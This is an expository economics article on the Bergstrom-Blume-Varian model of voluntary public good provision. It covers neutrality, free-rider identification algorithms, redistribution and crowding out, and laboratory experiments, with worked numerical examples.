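# Corner solutions in public good provision and the concentration of giving among the richest

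## The model of voluntary giving and its neutrality result

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for the others. The textbook chapter *Public Goods* uses national defence and radio as examples. Defences that secure a country protect everyone in it, and everyone in range of a transmitter can receive the same broadcast. Governments buy many public goods with tax money, but people also pay for them voluntarily, for instance by giving to charities. A person can then benefit from what others have paid for without paying anything, which economists call free riding.

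The theory of voluntary giving took its present form in the 1980s. Its best-known predictions are that many of the less wealthy give nothing and, as the economist James Andreoni argued in 1988, that only the richest give in a large population. A person who gives nothing is at a corner solution, meaning that their best choice lies at a limit of what they can choose. The limit here is zero, because nobody can make a negative gift by taking back money that others have put in.

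Most of this work rests on a model, usually called BBV, from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). By 2007 the paper was the second most cited in the history of the *Journal of Public Economics*, according to *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007). The model has many uses beyond charity. A survey in diagrams, also titled *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996), lists campaign funds for political parties, spending within families, and Kenyan communities that rely on their members' voluntary cooperation for social infrastructure. Other economists have applied the model to military alliances and open source software. AI safety research is a newer candidate, since a finding that makes AI systems safer can protect people who paid nothing towards it.

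### How a person decides what to give

Each person in the model starts with some wealth, w, and splits it between private consumption, x, and a gift, g, to the public good. The gift can be zero but not negative. One unit of wealth buys one unit of either. The gifts add up to the total provision, G, and everyone enjoys all of it. A person's wellbeing depends only on x and G, so they get no satisfaction from the act of giving, which economists call warm glow, and do not care who paid.

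Everyone chooses a gift at the same time, taking the others' gifts as fixed. The model's prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. People who give a positive amount in equilibrium are contributors, and together they form the contributing set. Everyone else is a non-contributor.

A small rearrangement makes the individual's decision much easier to follow. A person's budget is x + g = w. Write G₋ for the sum of everybody else's gifts and add it to both sides:

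x + G = w + G₋

Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, call the right-hand side the person's "full income", meaning their own wealth plus what others give. The person in effect divides this income between private consumption and the total amount of the public good, G. They cannot choose a G lower than G₋, because they cannot turn others' gifts into private consumption.

Let f(w + G₋) be the total provision that the person would choose with that full income if the restriction did not exist. Their actual gift is then

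g = max{ f(w + G₋) − G₋, 0 }

The person decides how much of the public good they want, subtracts what others provide, and gives the difference. If others provide at least as much as the person wants, the person gives nothing.

The model also assumes that private consumption and the public good are both normal goods, meaning that a person wants more of each as their wealth rises. An extra unit of full income therefore goes partly to each. So when others give one unit more, a contributor cuts their own gift by less than one unit.

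### A worked example

Take two people, each with wealth of 60, whose tastes lead them to spend half of their full income on the public good. (Measuring wellbeing by x multiplied by G produces exactly these tastes.) The formula for the gift becomes

g = max{ (w − G₋)/2, 0 }

Either person alone would give 30. With two people, each gives 20 in equilibrium. When one gives 20, the other has a full income of 80 and wants a total provision of 40, so they add the remaining 20. Total provision is 40, and each person keeps 40 for private consumption.

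Both people would be better off than in this outcome if each gave 30. Total provision would be 60 and private consumption 30, so x times G would be 1,800 for each of them instead of 1,600. But that is not an equilibrium, because someone who expects the other to give 30 does best by giving only 15. For this reason, voluntary giving generally supplies too little of a public good, and in a large economy the supply falls far short of the efficient amount, as Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) point out in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*

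Moving 10 from one person to the other makes their wealth 70 and 50. At first, the richer person spends half of the extra 10 on the public good and the poorer person cuts their gift by half of the loss, so they give 25 and 15. Each then responds to the other's new gift. The richer person sees the other giving 15 instead of 20 and raises their own gift to 27.5, while the poorer person sees the richer one giving 25 and drops to 12.5. The adjustments halve each time, and the gifts settle at 30 and 10. Total provision is still 40, and each person still keeps 40.

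| Wealth | Gifts | Total provision | Private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 40 | 40 and 40 |
| 70 and 50 | 30 and 10 | 40 | 40 and 40 |
| 80 and 40 | 40 and 0 | 40 | 40 and 40 |

In the last row, the poorer person has lost exactly the 20 they originally gave. Their full income is 40 + 40 = 80, and they want a total provision of 40. The richer person already supplies all of it, so the poorer person gives nothing and has just reached the corner.

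### The neutrality result and its proof

The pattern in the table is general. Neutrality is the result that shifting wealth among contributors, within limits, changes neither total provision nor anyone's private consumption. Warr (1983) first proved it in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*. He showed that it holds even when people differ in how much of an extra unit of income they would contribute, as long as everyone involved is a contributor. Earlier work had assumed that such differences would make redistribution affect the supply of a public good. Warr used calculus, whereas Bergstrom, Blume and Varian needed only the fact that each person chooses their best option. They also extended the analysis to populations in which some people give nothing.

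The proof mostly consists of adding up budgets. Because the public good is normal, a contributor wants exactly G at only one level of full income. G therefore determines that contributor's full income, and hence their private consumption, which we write as c(G). This function can differ from person to person, and it rises with G because private consumption is also normal.

Each contributor's wealth equals c(G) plus their gift. Add these budgets across the contributing set. The gifts sum to G, so

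total wealth of contributors = (sum of their c(G)) + G

The right-hand side rises with G, so only one value of G fits any given total on the left. Moving wealth from one contributor to another doesn't change that total, so G stays the same. Each contributor's private consumption, c(G), also stays the same, so their gift changes by exactly the amount they gained or lost. In the example, c(G) equals G, so the equation is 120 = 2G + G, and G is 40 however the two contributors divide the 120.

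The neutrality result also holds when givers have different tastes. Suppose a keen giver wants to spend half of full income on the public good and a lukewarm giver wants to spend a third. The keen giver's private consumption equals G and the lukewarm giver's is twice G, so if their combined wealth is 120, the equation becomes 120 = G + 2G + G, and total provision is 30. If the keen giver has 40 and the lukewarm giver has 80, they give 10 and 20. After a transfer of 10 from the lukewarm giver to the keen one, they give 20 and 10, and the total is still 30. With the other's gift held fixed, the keen giver would add 5 and the lukewarm giver would cut only about 3.3, but their responses to each other's changes eliminate this increase.

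The adding-up argument assumes that the same people give before and after the transfer. Iritani and Yamamoto (2004), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, supply the missing reasoning. Suppose everyone changes their gift by exactly the change in their wealth. If a contributor gains 10, the others' gifts fall by 10 in total, so the contributor's full income is unchanged and they want the same G. Their best choice is to keep private consumption the same and put the whole 10 into the public good. The plan fails only if somebody would need to make a negative gift. Non-contributors outside the transfer have the same wealth and see the same total as before, so they still give nothing.

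This shows that the old allocation is still an equilibrium, but it is the model's prediction only if there is no other equilibrium. The 1986 paper included a proof of uniqueness, but Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently objected that the proof was faulty, although the theorem was true. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) published a clearer proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, remarking that they preferred to think of the original as "unduly opaque rather than wrong". Cornes and Hartley give the quickest proof. They write each person's gift as w − c(G), or zero if that is negative, where c(G) is the person's cutoff wealth, at or below which they give nothing. As G rises, the sum of these gifts falls or stays the same, so it can equal G at only one point.

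### What neutrality implies

For a given set of contributors, total provision depends on their combined wealth and not on how it is divided among them. With the half-and-half tastes of the example, Cornes and Hartley calculate that one more unit of wealth for a set of n contributors raises total provision by 1/(n + 1). That is a third of a unit for two contributors, an eleventh for ten and less than a hundredth for a hundred. A sole contributor would put half of the extra unit into the public good, but with more contributors, most of it goes into private consumption, spread over all of them.

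Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, observe that it also makes no difference to a contributor whether a windfall goes to them or to another contributor. If either person in the first example receives an extra 3, total provision rises from 40 to 41, and so does each person's private consumption. Contributors with identical tastes end up equally well off even if their wealth is very unequal.

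Taxes work the same way. Suppose the government takes 10 from each of the two people with 60 and spends the 20 on the public good. Each person now has 50 and wants a total of 40 spent on the public good. The government provides 20 and the other person gives 10, so each gives 10. Private gifts have fallen by 20, the amount the government added. Economists call this kind of fall in private giving crowding out.

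Faias and colleagues report that Robin Boadway and Michael Keen called the neutrality and inequality results "apparently implausible" and explored modified versions of the model. The results depend on people caring about the total and not about their own gift as such, and on a unit of the public good costing every contributor the same. The model also has only one public good. Warr noted that his proof does not carry over directly to two or more, although later work recovered neutrality where donors overlap. If one person funds cause A, another funds both A and B, and a third funds only B, a transfer from the A donor to the B donor can still leave each cause's total unchanged, because the person who funds both moves money from B to A.

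### The two conditions

Even when every assumption holds, neutrality requires that the transfer involve only contributors and that nobody lose more than their original gift. Warr stated both conditions in 1983.

The neutrality argument does not apply to non-contributors because they have no gift to adjust. Someone who gives nothing and loses 10 has to cut private consumption by 10, and if the money goes to a contributor, the total wealth of the contributors rises. Neutrality also requires that no contributor lose more than they were giving. A contributor absorbs a loss by giving less, but once the gift reaches zero, any further loss comes out of private consumption. In the example, each person gives 20 at the start, so neutrality holds for every division of the 120 from 40–80 to 80–40. Ley shows the same limit geometrically.

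How often these conditions hold depends on how unequal people are. According to the University of Pisa course notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), everybody is more likely to give in communities where people have similar wealth. The remaining questions about corner solutions arise when one of the two conditions fails, either because a transfer involves people who were giving nothing or because it takes more from a contributor than they gave.

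## How the model decides who gives and who does not

Applying the neutrality result requires knowing who gives. Whether a person gives depends on their wealth, their tastes and how much others provide. The problem is easiest when everyone has the same tastes, because wealth then determines who gives.

### Cutoff wealth when tastes are the same

If everyone has the same tastes, the cutoff wealth c(G), which contributors keep for private consumption, is the same for everyone. Call it w*. A contributor's gift is then

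g = w − w*

So contributors give away everything above w*, and people with less than w* give nothing. A person with exactly w* is indifferent between giving a little and giving nothing.

Suppose five people have wealth of 100, 60, 40, 20 and 10, and all have the half-and-half tastes of the earlier example. The richest would give 50 if no one else gave. The person with 60 would then have a full income of 110 and want a total of 55, so they would add 5. Once both give, their combined wealth of 160 must equal 3G, so total provision G is about 53.3. With these tastes, the cutoff equals G. The richest gives 46.7 and the second richest gives 6.7. The person with 40 has a full income of 93.3 and wants a total of 46.7, which is less than the other two already provide, so they give nothing.

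| Wealth | Gift | Private consumption | Wellbeing (x times G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 2,844 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 2,844 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 2,133 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,067 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 533 |

Gifts are much more unequal than wealth. The richest person owns 43% of the wealth but gives 87.5% of the total. Yet the two contributors are equally well off, as contributors with identical tastes always are. Faias and colleagues also prove that everyone below the cutoff has less private consumption and lower utility, the economist's measure of wellbeing, than the contributors. The non-contributors still gain much from the others' gifts. If the person with 40 were alone, they would give 20 and keep 20, and x times G would be 400 instead of 2,133.

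The formula g = w − w* compares different people in the same equilibrium. A contributor who becomes richer gives away less than the whole gain, because the cutoff w* rises along with total provision.

### When tastes differ

People with different tastes keep different amounts at the same G, so each taste has its own cutoff. McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing And the Equilibrium Provision*, credit this version of the result to Andreoni's 1988 paper. Among people with the same tastes, those at or below their cutoff give nothing, and the others give everything they have above it. This is useful when a large population has only a few kinds of taste. If everyone's tastes differ, there are as many cutoffs as people, and ranking people by wealth no longer separates those who give from those who don't.

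Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, rank people by another number, the free-rider-inducing supply. This is the amount that others must provide before a particular person stops giving. Write it as G°. It is the solution to

G° = f(w + G°)

When others provide G°, the total is exactly what the person wants, so they have no reason to add anything. The person gives if others provide less than G° and gives nothing otherwise. Cutoff wealth describes the same boundary, but it is the wealth at which a person stops giving for a fixed G, whereas G° is the provision at which they stop for a fixed wealth.

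With half-and-half tastes, the equation becomes G° = (w + G°)/2, so a person's free-rider-inducing supply is equal to their wealth. More generally, suppose someone wants to spend a constant share s of full income on the public good. Then

G° = w × s/(1 − s)

The giving rule in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Algorithm for Identifying Free Riders* (Suzuki, Itaya and colleagues, 2018) leads to the same formula when a unit of the public good costs one unit of wealth. A person with wealth of 60 who would spend half of full income on the public good stops giving when others provide 60. A person with wealth of 100 who would spend only a fifth stops when others provide 25.

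### The Andreoni-McGuire algorithm

The general procedure in *On the private provision of public goods* was trial and error. It starts with any set of people, assumes that they are the contributors, and calculates the total provision that would result. If anybody in the set does not want to give at that total, or anybody outside it does, the procedure moves on to another set. In the five-person example, a first guess might be the three richest people. Their wealth of 200 implies a G of 50, but the person with 40 would have to give −10, so the guess is wrong.

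Andreoni and McGuire accept that this procedure is logically correct but expect it to be "time-consuming and frustrating". Five people can form 31 contributing sets, and twenty people can form more than a million. The 1986 paper also had a shortcut, but it worked only for people with identical tastes.

Their own algorithm has two steps:

1. Work out every person's free-rider-inducing supply and rank people from the highest to the lowest. The person at the top always contributes.
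2. Take the next person down, and work out how much wealth this person and everyone ranked above them would need in order to sustain a total provision equal to this person's G°. If they need more than they have, the person contributes, and the next person's turn comes. If they have enough, the person gives nothing, and neither does anybody ranked lower.

As in the proof of neutrality, the wealth that a group needs is the sum of its members' c(G) plus G itself.

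In the five-person example, the richest person has 100 and contributes. The person with 60 has a G° of 60. To sustain that total, the top two would each have to keep 60 and together pay 60 for the public good, which makes 180. They have only 160, so the person with 60 contributes. The person with 40 has a G° of 40. The top three would each have to keep 40 and together pay 40, which makes 160. They have 200, so the person with 40 gives nothing, and there is no need to test the people with 20 and 10.

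If the group has less wealth than it needs, it would provide less than the tested person's G° by itself, so the tested person gives. People further down the ranking cannot change this, because they stop giving at a lower total than the tested person does. If the group has enough wealth, the tested person does not give. They would give only if total provision were below their G°, but at that lower total everyone in the group would keep less for themselves, and the group's gifts would add up to more than the total, which is impossible.

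For twenty people, the algorithm needs at most nineteen tests, and the equilibrium has to be solved only once, after the contributors are known. Shrestha and Cheong (2007), in *An Alternative Algorithm for Identifying Free Riders*, proposed another method, which starts from a hypothetical equilibrium without free riders. The five-person example suggests why that can save work. If all five people followed the rule g = w − G, even where it made their gifts negative, total provision would be 230/6, or about 38.3. Replacing the negative gifts with zeros can only raise the total. Anyone who would stop giving at a total below 38.3 is therefore a non-contributor, which rules out the people with 20 and 10 in one step.

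Under the algorithm, even the richest person can end up giving nothing. Suppose the person with 100 now spends only a fifth of full income on the public good, while the other four keep their half-and-half tastes. The richest person's G° falls to 25, which puts them third, behind the people with 60 and 40. The person with 60 contributes automatically. The person with 40 passes the test, since the top two would need 120 and have 100. At a total of 25, the richest person would want to keep 100 and the other two 25 each. Including the 25 for the public good, the three would need 175. They have 200, so the richest person gives nothing.

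Total provision in this case is 33.3. The person with 60 gives 26.7 and the person with 40 gives 6.7, leaving each with 33.3, a third of what the richest person keeps. McGuire and Shrestha also note that the richest person can be a free rider if their taste for the public good is weak enough. The contributors are always the people with the highest free-rider-inducing supplies. These are also the richest people if everyone has the same tastes, but if tastes differ, someone of modest wealth who values the public good highly can rank above a rich person who values it little.

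### Replacement functions and dropout values

Cornes and Hartley use a graph to reach the same division between contributors and non-contributors. For any total provision G, there is one amount that a given person would choose to put back in full if somebody removed it from G. This amount is the person's gift at that total, and they call the rule that links each total to the gift the person's replacement function. With half-and-half tastes, the gift is w − G, or zero if that is negative.

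Each person's curve starts at their "standalone value", the amount they would provide if nobody else gave. For the person with 100, this is 50. The curve falls as G rises and reaches zero at the person's "dropout value". This equals the free-rider-inducing supply, because when a person gives nothing, others provide the whole total.

The equilibrium is where the sum of the curves crosses the 45-degree line, because the gifts people want to make there add up to exactly G. The contributors are the people whose own curves are still above zero at that point.

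| Total provision (G) | Gift from person with 100 | Gift from person with 60 | Gifts from the other three | Sum of gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 53.3 | 46.7 | 6.7 | 0 | 53.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the total were 50, the five people would want to give 60 between them, so 50 is too low to be an equilibrium. If it were 60, they would want to give only 40, so 60 is too high. The amount they want to give equals the total at 53.3, which is the equilibrium, as before.

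This method works well for large and varied groups because everyone responds to the same G, so adding a person only means adding a curve. In the usual analysis, each person responds to the sum of everybody else's gifts, which differs from person to person. Suppose a sixth person with half-and-half tastes and wealth of 50 joins the example. Their curve reaches zero at 50, before the crossing point, so nothing changes. If the newcomer has 90 instead, total provision rises to 63.3. The person with 60, who was giving 6.7, stops giving, and the contributors are now the people with 100 and 90. Andreoni's result for large populations comes from repeating this addition many times.

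McGuire and Shrestha work backwards from a level of total provision, G, to find all the groups that could produce it. G and a person's tastes determine that person's cutoff, and a group provides G if its members' wealth above their cutoffs adds up to G. Many very different groups meet this condition. With half-and-half tastes, five people with 64 each would provide 53.3 in total, the same as in the unequal example, although they have 320 between them instead of 230. One person with 106.7 would provide the same amount alone, however many others had less than 53.3.

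Some people may have no dropout value. Cornes and Hartley describe tastes for which private consumption levels off below the person's wealth as G rises. Somebody with 100 who never wants more than 90 for private consumption will give at least 10 however much others provide. Most models rule this out by assumption, including Andreoni's 1988 paper, as Cornes and Hartley point out. The possibility matters more when people get a warm glow from giving. *Andreoni-McGuire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* (Yildirim 2014) extends the ranking method to warm-glow donors, some of whom may never stop giving.

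### Unequal costs and several public goods

So far, a unit of the public good has cost everyone the same. Cornes and Hartley also let the cost differ, for example when one country can reduce pollution more cheaply than another. With half-and-half tastes, a person's dropout value is then their wealth divided by their cost per unit, so people who can provide the good cheaply are more likely to contribute.

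Someone who can provide the public good at a lower cost can end up worse off than someone who can't. Suppose two people have the same tastes and wealth of 60 each, but one can provide each unit at half the usual cost. That person spends 30 and provides 60 units. This equals the other person's dropout value, so the other person gives nothing and keeps 60, while the provider keeps 30. Cornes and Hartley prove that when two people with the same tastes both contribute, the one with the higher cost is better off, whatever their wealth.

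A second public good complicates the question of who gives, because a person can contribute to one good and not the other. Suzuki and colleagues note that the earlier algorithms work only for a single public good, and they provide one for several. In their model, each person wants the public goods in a particular ratio. With two goods, a giver contributes only to the one that is scarce relative to their preferred ratio, unless the actual ratio matches it, in which case they may give to both. Two people who want different ratios therefore cannot both give to both goods.

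The model can also fail to predict a unique pattern of giving. With one public good, the prediction is unique if both the public good and private consumption are normal, but Suzuki and colleagues find that this condition is not enough with several. If two people want two public goods in the same ratio and each gives to both, the model may determine how much of each good is provided but not who pays for which. Suzuki and colleagues consider this case rare, since a slight change in tastes or wealth is enough to remove it.

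## What happens when a transfer changes who gives

In the five-person example, total provision is 53.3. The people with wealth of 100 and 60 give 46.7 and 6.7, and those with 40, 20 and 10 give nothing. A transfer among them can raise, lower or not change total provision, depending on who gains, who loses and the size of the transfer.

Cornes and Hartley give a simple test for whether a transfer raises or lowers total provision. It compares the old total with the sum of the gifts that people would want to make with their new wealth if total provision stayed the same. Provision rises if the sum is larger and falls if it is smaller. In the example, everyone wants to keep 53.3 at the old total and give away any wealth above that amount. The table applies the test to five transfers and identifies people by their initial wealth.

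| Transfer | Wealth afterwards | Gifts wanted at the old total of 53.3 | Number of contributors afterwards | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from the person with 60 to the person with 100 | 105, 55, 40, 20, 10 | 53.3 | 2 | 53.3 |
| 20 from the person with 60 to the person with 100 | 120, 40, 40, 20, 10 | 66.7 | 1 | 60 |
| 20 from the person with 100 to the person with 40 | 80, 60, 60, 20, 10 | 40 | 3 | 50 |
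| 5 from each of the three non-contributors to the person with 100 | 115, 60, 35, 15, 5 | 68.3 | 2 | 58.3 |
| Full equality | 46 each | 0 | 5 | 38.3 |

### Transfers between contributors

Moving 5 from the person with 60 to the person with 100 is neutral. The first person's gift falls from 6.7 to 1.7, the second person's rises from 46.7 to 51.7, and nobody's private consumption changes.

A transfer of 20 from the person with 60 to the richest person is more than the 6.7 that the person with 60 was giving. The first 6.7 is still neutral and reduces their gift to zero. The remaining 13.3 comes out of their private consumption, which falls from 53.3 to 40. The richest person is now the only contributor and spends half of the extra 13.3 on the public good, so total provision rises by 6.7, to 60.

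A transfer between contributors can therefore raise total provision but never lower it. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved this for any mix of tastes and any change in the distribution of wealth that leaves the current contributors' combined wealth the same. If negative gifts were possible, the gifts these contributors would want to make at the old total would still add up to that total. Replacing any negative gifts with zeros raises the sum, and gifts from new contributors would raise it further.

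They also proved that when a redistribution among contributors raises total provision, no one new starts giving and at least one of the original contributors stops, as the person with 60 does here.

### Transfers between contributors and non-contributors

The 1986 theorems also cover transfers to a current contributor from anybody else, which either raise total provision or leave it unchanged. Suppose 5 is taken from each of the three non-contributors and the 15 is given to the richest person. The non-contributors have no gifts to cut, so each loses 5 of private consumption. The contributors' combined wealth rises from 160 to 175, and a third of the increase goes to the public good, bringing the total to 58.3. The other 10 is split equally between the two contributors' private consumption, although only one of them received any money. Whether the non-contributors are better off depends on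 how much they value the extra 5 of the public good.

A transfer in the other direction usually lowers provision. Suppose the richest person transfers 20 to the person with 40. The first 10 reduces the contributors' combined wealth, and total provision falls by a third of that amount, from 53.3 to 50. The recipient now has 50, which is the new cutoff for contributing, so both people are contributors from this point and the second 10 is neutral. Total provision falls even though the transfer adds a contributor, because the recipient keeps the first 10 for private consumption.

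The size of a transfer can decide its direction. Suppose the person with 60 gives money to the person with 40:

- If 10 moves, both have 50 and neither gives. The richest person provides 50 alone, so the total falls.
- If 20 moves, the two people have simply swapped places, and the total is 53.3 again.
- If 30 moves, they have 30 and 70. The person with 70 is now a contributor alongside the richest person, and the total rises to 56.7.

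Faias and colleagues prove that a transfer between two non-contributors leaves total provision unchanged as long as the recipient stays below the cutoff. They call this partial neutrality, because the two people's private consumption does change. If the person with 20 gives everything to the person with 40, the first 13.3 has no effect on provision. The remaining 6.7 takes the recipient above the cutoff and raises the total to 55.

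### Equalising transfers

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that if everyone has the same tastes, an equalising transfer, which narrows the wealth gap between two people, never raises total provision. Such a transfer lowers total provision if any of the money goes from a contributor to a non-contributor.

At a given total, one more unit of wealth raises the gift of someone above the cutoff by a full unit and doesn't change the gift of someone below it. Moving a unit of wealth from someone above the cutoff to someone below it therefore reduces their combined gifts by one unit.

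Full equality has the largest effect of this kind. Everyone has 46, which is less than the old cutoff, so nobody would give if the total stayed at 53.3. The total falls until giving becomes worthwhile again, and it settles at 38.3, with each person giving 7.7. This is the lowest total that any distribution of the same 230 can produce, and every distribution in which all five people give produces it. The highest is 115, which requires one person to own everything.

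The result about equalising transfers depends on identical tastes. In the earlier variation, the richest person would spend only a fifth of full income on the public good and gives nothing, while the people with 60 and 40 provide 33.3. Moving 10 from the richest person to the person with 40 makes wealth more equal and raises total provision to 36.7, because the money goes from a non-contributor to a contributor. When tastes differ, the effect of a transfer on provision depends more on whether the people who gain and lose are contributors than on whether they are rich.

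### How strongly total provision responds

The examples so far used a response of one third of a unit for each unit of contributors' wealth, or one half when there was only one contributor. Cornes and Hartley derive a formula for any tastes, which Cornes and Sandler had published in 2000. Let s be the share of an extra unit of full income that a contributor would spend on the public good. The formula can be written as

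change in G per unit of contributors' wealth = 1 / (1 + sum of (1/s − 1) over all contributors)

This is because a contributor wants one more unit of the public good only if their full income rises by 1/s, and they then spend the other 1/s − 1 on private consumption. For G to rise by one unit, the contributors' combined wealth must therefore rise by enough to cover that unit and every contributor's extra private consumption.

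With half-and-half tastes, each contributor adds 1 to the sum, which gives the 1/(n + 1) of the earlier examples. A contributor who would spend only a tenth of extra income on the public good adds 9. If the only contributors are that person and one half-and-half donor, each extra unit of wealth raises total provision by 1/11 of a unit, the same as with ten half-and-half contributors. Most of the extra money goes to the less keen donor's private consumption, whichever of the two receives it.

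The formula holds only while the same people contribute. When someone stops giving, their term drops out of the formula, and total provision responds more strongly to the wealth of the remaining contributors. In the five-person example, the response rises from a third to a half when the person with 60 stops giving.

### Taxes and crowding out

A tax that pays for the public good works like a transfer to a contributor. Suppose the government takes 1 from each of the five people and spends the 5 on the public good. The two contributors offset the 2 they paid by giving 2 less, so only the 3 from the non-contributors is new money. Total provision rises by 1, a third of that new money, from 53.3 to 54.3. Private gifts fall by 4, from 53.3 to 49.3, so private donors offset 80% of the government's spending. The two contributors spend the other 2 from the non-contributors on private consumption,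 1 each.

The amount of crowding out depends on who pays.

| Source of the money | Public spending | Total provision | Fall in private gifts | Share crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 from each of the two contributors | 5 | 53.3 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 from each of the two contributors | 20 | 55 | 18.3 | 92% |
| 1 from each of the five people | 5 | 54.3 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 from each of the three non-contributors | 15 | 58.3 | 10 | 67% |
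| A grant from outside the group | 20 | 60 | 13.3 | 67% |
| A larger grant from outside the group | 100 | 100 | 53.3 | 53% |

Crowding out is complete only if the whole tax falls on contributors and nobody pays more in tax than they were giving. A tax of 10 on each contributor breaks the second condition, because the person with 60 was giving only 6.7. The other 3.3 of their tax comes out of their private consumption. The richest person, now the only contributor, offsets half of that 3.3 by giving less, and total provision rises by the other half.

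Taxing the three non-contributors 5 each raises the total by 5, just as handing their 15 to the richest person did.

A grant from outside the group crowds out less private giving per unit as people stop contributing. The first 20 raises total provision by a third of its value, at which point the person with 60 stops giving. The next 80 raises it by half its value. Once the grant reaches 100, the richest person stops too, and every further unit adds a full unit to the total because there is no private giving left to crowd out.

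All of this assumes that people understand what the government does with their taxes. According to Faias and colleagues, Itaya, de Meza and Myles (2002) call this understanding "see-through".

### When the direction becomes uncertain

The theorems assume one private good, one public good and full knowledge of everybody's wealth. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make the effect of a transfer harder to predict.

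With several private goods, a transfer can change prices. If money moves to people who spend a lot on housing, for example, rents may rise, and a contributor who rents their home can then afford less of everything, including gifts. Even a transfer between two non-contributors can therefore affect total provision. Villanacci and Zenginobuz (2007), whose work Faias and colleagues review, studied an economy with several private goods and rising costs of producing the public good. They found that transfers among contributors remain neutral if they are made in the good in which prices are measured. A transfer between contributors and non-contributors, however, can raise or lower total provision, whereas in the simple model moving money from a non-contributor to a contributor always raises it.

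These results assume each donor is too small to influence prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* examines donors, such as countries, that consider how their gifts change the relative prices of private goods. Neutrality then fails even when the countries have identical technology, preferences and endowments.

With several public goods, the effect depends on how donors overlap, as in the earlier example of a person who funds both cause A and cause B. Cornes and Itaya (2010) extend that example to longer chains, in which each donor gives to a cause that the next one also supports. Transfers among people linked in this way are neutral only if everyone who links two causes keeps giving to both. If 10 moves from the A donor to the B donor, the person who funds both has to shift 10 from B to A. If they were giving only 6 to B, they can shift only 6 and then no longer fund B. The remaining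 4 generally changes how much each cause receives.

Private information about income weakens the theorems even when there is only one public good. Barbieri and Malueg (2016), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, assume that each person's income is partly random and known only to that person. People must then choose their gifts without knowing what others can afford, so they cannot offset one another's gains and losses exactly. They find that if a government taxes income proportionally and returns the expected revenue in equal payments, provision can rise or fall even if the set of contributors does not change. They also find that donors may offset less than, exactly, or more than the full amount of government spending.

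### Laboratory tests of redistribution

Economists have tested these predictions by giving people tokens to divide between a private account, which pays only the person who uses it, and a group account, which pays everyone in the group. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so the model's predictions are exact for participants who care only about their own earnings.

*The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) reports an experiment with groups of three, some with equal endowments and others with one rich and two poor members. Each group's endowments stayed fixed for all 15 rounds. A participant who kept x tokens in a group that gave G earned x + G + xG, which leads to the same gift formula as the half-and-half tastes in the earlier examples. The model therefore predicts that the group will give a quarter of its tokens as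 long as all three members give. Once each poor member has less than a quarter of the tokens, only the rich member should give, and further inequality should raise the total.

The group totals fitted this pattern. Groups with small differences in endowments gave about as much as equal groups, and groups with large differences gave more. But poor participants gave more than predicted, and rich participants gave less. In a later handbook chapter on three-person groups, Chan, Mestelman and Muller also report that the totals supported neutrality but the individual gifts did not match the model.

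Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, point out two limits of the 1996 design. It compared separate groups with different endowments, so no participant experienced a redistribution. Participants could also give only whole tokens, so several combinations of individual gifts were equilibria, which may have made it hard for them to coordinate.

The experiment involved 128 students in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds and then an unannounced second ten. In some groups, every member had 20 tokens per round in the first ten rounds, while in the second ten two members had 15 and two had 25. Other groups had the reverse order, and control groups kept the same endowments throughout. A participant who kept x tokens earned 41x − x² + 15G, where G was the group's total gift, and so earned the most by keeping 13 tokens and giving the rest.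 The predicted gifts were 7 from each member under equality, and 2 from each poor member and 12 from each rich one under inequality, for a total of 28 in both cases.

Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2012), in *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment*, repeated the design with a redistribution large enough to change who contributes. The unequal endowments were 5, 5, 35 and 35 tokens. Poor members had fewer than the 13 tokens they would want to keep, so they should give nothing, while rich members should give 22 each. The predicted total rises from 28 under equality to 44 under inequality.

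| Experiment and order of rounds | Gift per poor member, predicted and actual | Gift per rich member, predicted and actual | Total under equality, predicted and actual | Total under inequality, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice and colleagues, equality first | 2 and 4.6 | 12 and 13.7 | 28 and 40.5 | 28 and 36.5 |
| Maurice and colleagues, inequality first | 2 and 6.3 | 12 and 11.2 | 28 and 32.9 | 28 and 34.9 |
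| Rouaix and colleagues, equality first | 0 and 1.2 | 22 and 22.9 | 28 and 40.0 | 44 and 48.4 |
| Rouaix and colleagues, inequality first | 0 and 1.5 | 22 and 22.5 | 28 and 32.4 | 44 and 48.1 |

The small redistribution had no statistically significant effect on total contributions. They fell by 4 tokens in the groups that began with equality and by 2 in those that began with inequality, but they also fell slightly in the control groups. This supports neutrality, though each order of play had only eight groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

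The large redistribution changed total giving in the predicted direction. Total giving rose by 8.4 tokens when endowments became unequal and fell by 15.7 when they became equal, compared with a predicted change of 16 in each case. Both changes were statistically significant. The rise was smaller than predicted partly because of the participants who became rich. They gained 15 tokens each and were predicted to give all of them, but they raised their gifts by only 12.2.

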